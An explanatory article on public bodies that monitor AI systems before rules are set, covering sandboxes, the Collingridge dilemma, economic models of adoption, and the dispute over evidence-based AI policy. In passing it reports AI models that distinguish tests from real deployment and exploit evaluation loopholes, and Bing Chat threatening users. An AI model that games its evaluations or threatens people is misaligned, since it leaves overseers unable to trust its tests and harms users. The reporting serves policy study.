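# Observation bodies that monitor AI systems before rules are set

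## What an observation body is and what problem it answers

An observation body is a public body whose main task is to gather evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the people who will later write or revise the rules. Some governments and researchers think lawmakers should see how AI behaves in practice before writing binding rules, and observation bodies provide that evidence. The two main forms are monitoring agencies, which track many systems and firms continuously, and regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited trials in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision.

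A hiring tool illustrates the difficulty. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on automated recruitment. Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs and asks every candidate who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Suppose a software firm sells the assessment, which marks down older candidates. The firm would have trouble noticing, since it may never learn who got a job and may hold no reliable record of candidates' ages. The employer knows the scores and who was hired but may not have compared them. The regulator has this information only if someone provides it.

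The ICO found much the same lack of knowledge in practice. Between August 2023 and May 2024 its auditors examined makers of AI hiring tools, with the makers' consent, and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Many makers tracked accuracy and bias, but others had not tested accuracy. Some tools inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity from the application or even the name alone, and such inferences are too unreliable for checking bias. The ICO then talked to more than 30 employers that buy such tools, who took part voluntarily, for the 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. A few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias, but many had not fully assessed fairness or asked whether their results were discriminatory. The ICO looked at procedures and, in its own words, "did not cover outcomes", so two inquiries by a regulator with legal powers did not establish how the tools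 treat applicants.

### The information gap

Economists use the term information asymmetry for cases where one side knows something relevant that the other does not, and such cases are common in AI policy. OpenAI left the size, training data and computing power of its GPT-4 language model out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, noted in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023). *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) describes officials at public agencies who must choose an AI system to buy while relying largely on what the vendor tells them.

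The asymmetry is greatest for systems that a developer uses only inside the company, because they produce none of the user complaints, press reports or researchers' tests that a product on sale does. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this creates a circular problem, since a regulator must already know about a system before it can demand information about it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

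The hiring tool poses a different problem, because the firm may not know the answer either. A duty to disclose gives government only what firms already know, so it would not settle the question about older candidates if the firm never ran the test. Somebody has to assemble test data, obtain results from employers and compare them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the evidence on scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI, where researchers have documented many cases but have little systematic data on how common or severe they are. An observation body therefore needs access to what firms know and the means to measure what nobody has yet measured.

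### The Collingridge dilemma

If governments wait until they know more about a technology, it may by then be hard to change. The standard account of this problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. To avoid a technology's harms, he argued, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the social effects to justify it. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

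*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and legislators could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but they could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Everyone can see those harms today, but the car is now hard to change because so many other technologies have developed around it and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, adds the political cause that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form as it spreads. An employer that has rebuilt its recruitment around a scoring tool, and no longer has staff to read 10,000 applications, has such an interest.

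Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless for a new technology, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. Monitoring is only part of this. Genus and Stirling stress that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to resist the dogmatism of experts, which thrives when experts face little scrutiny or their scrutineers aren't independent. They cite the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. A good observation body can therefore help reveal mistakes sooner,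 but it cannot reduce the expense of undoing them.

Croy also objects that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, since people lacked the foresight to look for it and the instruments to detect it. Observers have to begin with some idea of what might go wrong. Croy replies that knowledge comes by degrees, so a forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports this with evidence from environmental regulation, where many new technologies did harm through mechanisms that scientists already understood.

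The dilemma is thus milder for some uses of AI than for others. Discrimination in hiring is an old harm that statisticians know how to measure, but the ICO lacked the data. The dilemma is more severe for AI as a whole. The same article lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks and a rule based on that name is likely to regulate the wrong ones.

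### Three tests for an observation body

A public body counts as an observation body if it passes three tests.

- **Main task:** most of its work consists of gathering evidence about AI systems.
- **Audience:** its findings go to people who can make or change rules, such as a parliament, a ministry or a regulator with rule-making powers.
- **Powers:** it has little or no power to set general rules itself.

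The audience test excludes pure research institutes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that information about developers' safety practices helps clarify whether further intervention is necessary, and this information is useful only if it reaches someone who can intervene. The powers test separates the people who collect the evidence from the people who make decisions based on it. This protects the evidence from officials who want their own rules vindicated, but it also means that the decision-makers may ignore it.

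Several familiar institutions resemble observation bodies but fail at least one test. An enforcement inspectorate, for example, investigates whether firms have broken existing rules. The European Commission's AI Office is moving toward this role. Under a recent amending law, the Digital Omnibus, it can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, as the CADE Project reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Its staff will learn a lot about AI, but mostly about conduct the law already covers, whereas an observation body can study conduct that no rule yet forbids.

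A standards body writes technical specifications and methods of testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is one. Its remit is much wider than an observation body's, but it has done the same kind of work. In 2019 it evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) uses this evaluation as a model of what governments could do routinely.

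Expert committees that meet occasionally easily pass the audience and powers tests. The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the report contains no policy recommendations. But its contributors synthesise other people's research, one edition at a time. Whittlestone and Clark argue that ad hoc expert meetings are too slow for AI, and that a government without continuous data will often not know which meeting to call.

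A private index is not a public body, even if its figures are useful. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses. That figure compares national policies and doesn't show how the systems behave. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries more generally about outside providers, because commercial interests may decide which information becomes available, and a government that depends on that information will get a skewed picture.

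### Hard cases

A safety regulator fails the main-task test even if it also publishes statistics. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper contrast this visibility with the situation in AI. If the Commission published every reading, it would be a superb source of evidence, but its main task would still be to regulate the plants.

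The ICO is closer to the borderline. It described its 2026 findings as the product of voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and that project was effectively observation. The office as a whole is still an enforcer that sometimes observes. Combining the two roles may be an advantage, since the makers of hiring tools accepted 97% of its auditors' 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. These figures don't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of knowing that the ICO can also penalise.

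A sandbox that tests compliance with a law already passed is harder to classify. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act gives sandboxes five aims, among them legal certainty, innovation and faster market access. Only one is "evidence-based regulatory learning", so it is doubtful whether such a sandbox passes the main-task test. It passes the audience test to the extent that lessons reach officials who can amend the Act or its guidance. Member states must have national sandboxes by 2 August 2027, and the Act's duties for high-risk employment systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hiring tool that enters a sandbox opened on the deadline will have at most four months before those duties bind its maker. Lessons could still improve guidance and later amendments, but they would come too late to shape the duties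 themselves.

The last case is a testing programme that can block a product. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, comes close to this. According to Kwon and Casper, officials could request a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training), Congress would receive annual updates, and enforcement would apply when a developer releases a system externally. Blocking one product does not set a general rule, so the powers test does not exclude such a programme. The grounds for blocking matter more. If officials can stop a release only because the developer refuses to submit the system for testing, the power helps them collect evidence. But if they can stop it because the system tested badly, they are applying a standard of acceptable risk, and the programme has become a licensing authority.

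### When and how often to observe

Regulators distinguish tools used before a system reaches its users (ex ante) from tools used afterwards (ex post). The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the sandbox as an example of an ex ante tool, and regulatory inspection and audit as examples of ex post tools. In the hiring case, an ex ante test might run the software on pairs of invented applications that differ only in the candidate's age. An ex post study would use real shortlists from several employers to compare how candidates of different ages fared.

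An ex ante test can prevent harm, but its value depends on how closely it resembles real use. That resemblance has become harder to achieve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This makes ex post evidence more valuable, but such evidence arrives after people have been harmed and, if Collingridge was right, after change has become expensive. Some systems also have no clear before and after. As Kwon and Casper observe, developers can continuously retrain and reconnect an internal system without any release date. A body that waits for a release will never examine such a system.

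Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means doing this repeatedly over time, and the Ada Lovelace Institute specifies that the results should have a common format. The institute's model is inflation statistics. Statisticians condense thousands of prices into a single estimate, and because they use a consistent method, this year's figure can be compared with last year's.

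By this standard, the ICO has so far measured rather than monitored. It called its 2024 audits part of its "upstream monitoring", but it studied makers in one round and employers in the next, with different questions, so the two rounds can't show a trend. A single measurement can still have effects. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unequally across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. But someone has to repeat the test to find out whether such an improvement lasts or whether the next vendor makes the same mistake.

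### The two main forms

A monitoring agency follows many systems, firms or sectors at once, without admitting any of them to a trial. Whittlestone and Clark's is the best-known proposal for such an agency. AI Watch, a project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was an early attempt at this kind of tracking. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that AI Watch found benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores) and competitions were behind much of the recent progress in AI, but that policymakers could not learn from the scores alone what the systems could do. An agency that monitored hiring tools could compare outcomes across hundreds of employers, but it would probably learn less about why a particular tool favours one candidate over another.

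A regulatory sandbox gives a closer view of far fewer products. The term comes from computing, where programmers run untested code in a closed-off part of a system so that it cannot damage the rest. Financial regulators, starting with the UK's, adapted the idea to new services. A firm enters for a limited time and receives guidance and sometimes relief from certain rules. Because a sandbox is a trial rather than a body, the three tests apply to the unit that runs it. The maker of the hiring tool could agree with that unit on how to measure fairness, and both would have the results before any employer relied on the product. The regulator would get detailed findings, but only about one tool from a firm that had volunteered.

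## The argument for observing first, premise by premise

Both forms of observation take time, and people go on using AI systems while it passes. The alternative is direct rule-making, in which a government sets binding duties, bans or licences without a prior period of organised observation. The argument for observing first has five premises:

1. The harms are uncertain.
2. Observation will reduce the uncertainty in useful time.
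3. Any harm done meanwhile is tolerable or reversible.
4. A premature rule is costly or hard to undo.
5. Government will act on what it learns.

### A five-year example

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about one AI system over the next five years. The probability that the system is harmful is 0.3, and a harmful system costs society £100 million a year. A rule costs £20 million a year, whether or not the system is harmful, and removes all the harm.

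A rule imposed now costs 5 × 20 = 100 over five years. With no rule, the expected harm over the same period is 0.3 × 5 × 100 = 150. The government could instead watch the system for a year, at no expense, and learn for certain whether it is harmful. The expected harm in that year is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The government then needs a rule for the remaining four years only if the system proves harmful, which adds an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 × 20 = 24. The total is 54, little more than half the cost of a rule now. It is lower because there is a 70% chance that the system is harmless and needs no rule.

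These assumptions are generous to the observer. The last three rows of the table each change one of them.

| Policy | Arithmetic | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 5 × 20 | 100 |
| No rule | 0.3 × 5 × 100 | 150 |
| One year of perfect observation, then a rule if the system is harmful | (0.3 × 100) + (0.3 × 4 × 20) | 54 |
| The same, but a harmful system costs 300 in the first year | (0.3 × 300) + (0.3 × 4 × 20) | 114 |
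| The same, but observation misses half of harmful systems | (0.3 × 100) + (0.15 × 4 × 20) + (0.15 × 4 × 100) | 102 |
| The same, but the law arrives two years after the observation year | (0.3 × 3 × 100) + (0.3 × 2 × 20) | 102 |

In each of these three cases, the rule now gives a better result than observing first. With the other figures unchanged, observing first becomes the worse option once first-year harm exceeds about 253, once observation misses more than 48% of harmful systems, or once the law takes more than 23 months to follow.

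Smaller failures can also add up. Suppose that a harmful system costs 150 in the first year, that observation misses a quarter of harmful systems, and that the law takes one extra year. With only one of these failures, observing first would still be well ahead, at 69, 78 and 78 respectively. With all three, it costs 111: 45 in the first year, 30 in the second, 13.5 for the rules that the government does make and 22.5 for the harm it misses. The rule is then the better choice again.

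### Uncertain harms

The first premise is hard to deny for the most extreme risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the 25th and 75th percentiles of expert forecasts of these risks differ by a factor of about 100.

Other harms are much better established, and the premise fails for them. If the system in the example is certainly harmful, observing first leads to a loss of 180 (100 from the year of watching and 80 from the rule), compared with 100 for a rule now. The two options break even when the probability of harm is about 0.56, so a government with good reason to think harm is likelier than that does worse by waiting.

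People also dispute which harms are still uncertain. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, who argued that there was no massive evidence of discrimination by AI. But NIST's 2019 evaluation of facial recognition had already provided evidence to the contrary.

A defender of observation can reply that knowing a harm exists is not enough to decide what to do about it. An official may be sure that some hiring tools mark down older candidates but not know which tools do so, how often, or what remedy would work. That is a good reason to study hiring tools, but a weaker reason to postpone every rule about them, since a duty to test for age bias would be useful whatever the studies found.

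### Learning in useful time

Whittlestone and Clark are optimistic about the second premise. They argue that the AI technologies affecting society in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, so governments could have tracked synthetic media and computer vision long before they were widely used. Frequent harms can also be measured quickly. For example, a large employer makes enough hiring decisions in one season to compare how older and younger candidates fare.

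For rare disasters, however, a year without one is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) illustrate their economic model with a 20% chance that a new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, a first year without a disaster would lower that probability from 20% to about 19%, and even 20 such years would leave it above 8%.

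Koh and Sanguanmoo show how a developer can go wrong in these conditions. Each period without bad news makes the firm a little more confident, so it keeps developing. A regulator with the same belief would stop earlier, because it also counts the harm to everybody else. In the worst case, the resulting losses have no upper limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose letting firms experiment freely up to a hard limit on development, and moving that limit only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

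Observers can test a system directly for a dangerous ability or tendency instead of waiting for accidents. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, even though their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The second premise is therefore strongest for frequent harms with an accepted measure and weakest for rare harms that appear only in use.

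### Harm in the meantime

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms early enough to limit the damage. A trial of a hiring tool fits this fairly well. If the tool turns out to mark down older candidates, the employer can stop using it, reconsider the people it rejected and pay compensation.

Many uses are harder to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Bengio and colleagues add that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect several sectors at once, and fixing a model after release disrupts the organisations that rely on it.

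The example also adds together losses that fall on different people. A firm pays most of the cost of complying with a rule, while rejected applicants bear the harm from the year without one. A total loss of 54 may be better for society than a loss of 100 and still be unfair to the applicants.

Liability law offers a partial answer, since it can give a firm a reason to take care beforehand by making it pay for harm afterwards. In a recent economic model, Gans finds that such after-the-fact tools outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. But they work poorly when victims cannot trace the harm to its source. Bengio and colleagues report that tracing harm is often difficult with AI because developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

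The other answer is to limit how many people the system can reach during the observation period. Suppose the government in the example allows only a tenth of normal use in the first year. If a harmful system would cause harm of 300 in that year at normal use, the limit reduces the expected first-year harm from 90 to 9 and the total from 114 to 33. These figures leave out the benefits lost by people who can't use the system. But a limit on use is itself a binding rule, and it also reduces how much the observer can learn from watching the system in use.

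### The cost of a premature rule

Rules set early can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues cite rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the rule's drafters expected. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that governments acting on incomplete information may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks.

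But a legislature can repeal a rule. Suppose the government makes its rule at once, studies the system during the first year and repeals the rule if the system is harmless. The first year costs 20 and the later years cost 0.3 × 4 × 20 = 24, for a total of 44, compared with 54 for observing first. So even in the most favourable version of the example, observing first is better only if repeal is difficult or if the rule would prevent the observation.

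Both conditions are common. Rules can become entrenched much as technologies do, because firms that have paid to comply may not want cheaper competitors, and officials may not want to give up a programme. If a harmless system stays under the rule for all five years, the government wastes 80 after the first year. The provisional rule would beat observation only if repeal succeeded in more than four cases out of five. A clause that ends the rule automatically unless the legislature renews it would make its removal more likely.

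Whether a rule prevents observation depends on its content. A ban on hiring tools would leave no shortlists to study, but a duty to test the tools and report the results would give the regulator more evidence than it had before. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger against bans than against reporting duties.

### Acting on the findings

If government never acts on what it learns, the expected cost in the example is 150, the same as for no rule at all, plus the cost of observing. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to worry about this. They point out that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. They also distinguish problems that evidence can solve from those it can't, such as competition between companies and poor coordination between countries.

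Whittlestone and Clark argue that if nobody observes AI systems, AI products will take policymakers by surprise, and the result will be "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Slow legislation based on evidence may be better than fast legislation after a scandal. Whittlestone and Clark also expect government to use findings more readily if its own staff do the measuring, because those staff can choose questions that matter to policy and explain the answers to colleagues.

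This reply assumes that officials will still want to regulate when the time comes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats this as a question of time-consistency, meaning whether the regulator will have a reason to abandon its policy later. A promise to observe now and regulate afterwards can easily fail this test. Once a technology has spread, the regulator may no longer have a reason to regulate it, and a firm that foresees this can expand quickly to influence the decision. The fifth premise therefore needs something stronger than good intentions to support it, such as a law that fixes in advance who must decide and when.

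### Economic models of learning about harm

Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology while learning whether it is dangerous, which is a closely related question. Their answers depend heavily on whether people learn by waiting or by using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's risks by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Society assigns probability μ to the new technology being dangerous, in which case a disaster arrives at an average rate λ. As long as no disaster happens, society grows more optimistic, and μ falls according to the equation dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ). The speed of this learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. If the disaster comes, each sector that has adopted the technology has probability η of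 being unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is, the greater the damage.

Adopting the technology in a sector is worthwhile when the extra output today exceeds μ × λ × η times the lasting loss from being unable to switch back. Because μ falls over time and the technology improves, sectors should adopt it in order from safest to most dangerous. Adoption should start slowly and typically speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

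Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technical progress can justify slower adoption when the potential damage exceeds the benefits. Faster progress raises the damage from a future disaster, and it makes the long-run gains so large that a short delay matters little by comparison.

In their numerical illustration, the old technology grows by 2% a year, future income loses value at 4% a year, half the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. These illustrative periods are considerably longer because the two technologies are assumed to start out equally good, so the earliest adopters would take a risk for no immediate gain. In the slower-growth case, no sector adopts the new technology for roughly the first 18 years.

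Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose that regulators let low-damage sectors choose freely and keep the new technology out of high-damage sectors until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind improves on leaving firms alone. They call it a regulatory sandbox, but it is a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses, with no supervised trial. The model therefore supports observing before adoption, which is different from observing before making rules. The policy also requires regulators to have some idea at the start of which sectors are dangerous.

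In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning. In his main model, harm shows up only if people use the technology, and wider use makes a harmful technology easier to detect. Full use brings a benefit b in each of two periods, and a harmful technology also does damage d, which is greater than b. The probability of harm is μ, and society gives the second period a weight of δ.

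If society can reverse its decision, full use in the first period is worth b − μd immediately and δ(1 − μ)b later, because people keep the technology only if it proves harmless. Take b = 1, d = 4, μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. The first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject the technology. But the second period brings an expected gain of 0.63, which more than pays for the experiment. In general, adoption is worthwhile if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), here about 0.39, compared with 0.25 when there is nothing to learn. (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from its own payoffs.)

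The result changes if adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers, full adoption then loses 0.2 in the first period and a further expected 0.18 in the second, because nobody can act on the bad news. Gans finds that in this case a planner who is optimistic about AI should slow down and wait for evidence, while a somewhat pessimistic one may still allow limited use to learn.

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". It suits products that behave in the laboratory much as they do in use, such as many medicines and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Testing a hiring tool on invented applications would not show whether recruiters gradually stop reading the applications that the tool ranks low, or whether applicants learn to tailor their applications to the software.

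These findings give real but limited support to the argument for observing first. When learning depends on use and people can reverse their decisions, early use has value beyond its immediate benefits. But the planner in Gans's model directly controls how much AI society uses. A government without the power to withdraw a harmful product lacks the ability to reverse course, which is what makes the experiment worthwhile.

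In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning. The regulator in their model caps how far a technology may spread or develop in each period, starting with the first, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A firm may go more slowly if its private information is worrying, but no faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. When the technology can develop only in a finite number of steps, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that is time-consistent.

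Waiting can also be valuable because it gives researchers time to make a technology safer, though how much time they need is another unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on the pacing of AI, makes the productivity of safety research its central uncertainty. If that research progresses slowly, a year's delay adds little safety.

### The dispute over evidence

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe comes mainly from gaps in the scientific understanding of AI systems and from companies knowing more about their systems than outsiders do. Research can help with the first problem, but the second calls for disclosure, which companies often have commercial reasons to refuse. A central issue in the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is how far the law should compel them to disclose.

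The dispute became prominent in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. The AI publication Transformer observed that many people who called for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks. They implied that policymakers should leave those risks alone until researchers had learned more.

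Bommasani and sixteen colleagues took a more careful position in September 2024, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" and for studies of marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. In the meantime, they wanted more transparency and an early warning system based on laboratory tests and reports of harm. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses, so that people who disagree about the likelihood of large AI-assisted cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if evidence of them appeared.

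Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will systematically overlook some harms. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise employees not to write down dangers, because an opponent could later use the documents in court. Subtle harms are also harder to measure than obvious ones. Developers can train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse traits. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. The table's row in which observation misses half of harmful systems is therefore more realistic than the row in which it misses none.

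Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to industry that the original statement did not list. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they do not make it wrong.

Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how those facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change cast doubt on the science and argued that it was too early to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since a demand for evidence can be sincere and the risk can turn out to be small. But someone who rejects a rule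 for lack of data and also opposes a duty to report that data is asking only for delay, so a fairer test is whether those who ask for more evidence also support the means of obtaining it.

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including the registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, only the EU, among the seven jurisdictions they compared, required developers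 to report on their systems after release.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two kinds of rule are separated. Bommasani and colleagues also favour transparency, reports of harm and possibly a registry of capable models. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that policymakers set up reporting infrastructure to gather evidence from the leading developers.

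The remaining dispute is about how much study a reporting duty needs before it begins. Bommasani and colleagues see no solid evidence for the computing-power thresholds that decide which models the rules cover, and they want more rigorous research on the criteria. Casper and colleagues accept that the thresholds are crude, but argue that knowing which powerful models exist is worth the unnecessary paperwork if a registration rule covers the wrong company. Their argument is persuasive for registration, but an independent risk assessment costs considerably more, so an error in its scope matters more.

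Some companies fear that such duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work.

The five-year example gives a rough idea of what a reporting duty might be worth. Suppose the duty costs 2 a year and lets the government detect all harmful systems instead of half. The expected cost of observing first then falls from 102 to 64, including 10 for the duty, and observing first again costs less than making a rule now. The duty would not help if a harmful system could do 300 of damage in its first year, because that damage would occur before the government had finished observing.

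## Monitoring agencies: what they would measure and for whom

A reporting duty is worth imposing only if someone in government collects the reports, checks them and explains them to the people who write the rules. Proposals for a public body to do this go back to at least October 2018, when Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, called for a new federal authority on AI. Branigan (2018), in *Advocates Call For New US Federal Authority On Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim as building expertise so that government could later regulate the technology effectively.

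Ryan Clough, general counsel of Public Knowledge, set five goals for the proposed AI authority. It would help sector regulators with problems they share, protect public values when government buys and uses AI, bring AI specialists into the civil service, find gaps in the law, and coordinate American priorities for international governance. According to Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines*, Clough did not ask for sweeping rule-making powers. Axios expected objections from critics of big government and saw a risk that politics would skew the authority's agenda. Public Knowledge answered that a shared body would save money by avoiding duplicated work.

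Clough's authority would mainly have given advice, and none of its five goals was to measure AI systems. Its staff would have had to rely on whatever vendors and researchers chose to publish. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that government measure AI systems itself.

### Deployed systems and new capabilities

The first group of measurements that Whittlestone and Clark propose for governments covers AI systems already in use. An agency would test commercial products on prepared datasets for bias, potential misuse and robustness, meaning whether they keep working when conditions change. Where no accepted test exists, the government would pay for one. For example, recordings in different regional accents would show whether speech recognition works equally well for all speakers.

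The second group concerns capabilities that are still emerging from research. An agency can count papers, follow benchmark scores, and estimate how much data and computing power developers use. Some of these figures are more useful when compared. For example, ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image recognition, has harder variants with naturally confusing pictures or with objects shown as cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the ordinary set but not on the variants, the technology is becoming more capable without becoming equally reliable. Similarly, an agency might find that AI for attacking computer systems was advancing faster than AI for defending them, and government could then put more money into defence.

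Some fields, such as robotics, lack even a basic measure. Robots are expensive to test, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Amazon held an annual competition in picking and stowing items from 2015 to 2017. Whittlestone and Clark believe the company ended it because it was disappointed with the progress. A rule-maker interested in automation would have wanted the competition to continue, since evidence of slow progress is also useful.

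Whittlestone and Clark would begin with small pilot projects, each tied to a question that some part of government already has. They list eight:

- finding out whom AI datasets represent and whom they leave out
- analysing publications to see where a country is strong or weak in AI research
- holding competitions to measure progress in areas that matter for policy
- paying for better assessment methods in commercially important areas
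- tracking the use of AI for particular economic tasks, to prepare for changes in jobs
- recording cases of harm at national level
- counting the AI systems in use in each sector
- working out which organisations control the talent, data and computing power

The seventh project, a count of the employers that screen applicants with AI, would be a modest start on hiring tools. A regulator could use this to estimate how many people a rule on age bias could protect, though the count would not reveal any bias. The second and fourth projects serve industrial policy more than regulation, and an agency that is supposed to help national industry compete may be slow to publish bad news about that industry's products.

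Universities and contractors could do much of the work, but Whittlestone and Clark want government to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, meaning the combined datasets, search tools and indexes. Government could then reuse the infrastructure for new questions and depend less on outside organisations that may not last. In its 2023 survey of existing trackers, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that some had stopped and that others relied on unpaid volunteers.

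Whittlestone and Clark acknowledge that the typical failure of public ownership is a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. Their remedy is to tie the pilots to existing policy questions. They also would not give the agency privileged access to companies' internal information, so it could learn only what an ordinary customer could. That is enough for testing a face recognition product, but the agency would learn nothing about a model that a developer uses only in-house.

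### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not build this capacity:

1. Companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that imposes costs on others, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
2. Companies' information advantage over government would grow, and unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws.
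3. The private sector would fund its own measurement schemes, designed around narrow commercial interests.

Governments have since built some monitoring capacity, including national AI security institutes, so this is not a clean test of what happens without it. The first prediction has still held up well. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) observed that most governments did not know whether their courts or utility companies were using AI, even though hundreds of millions of people were using it daily.

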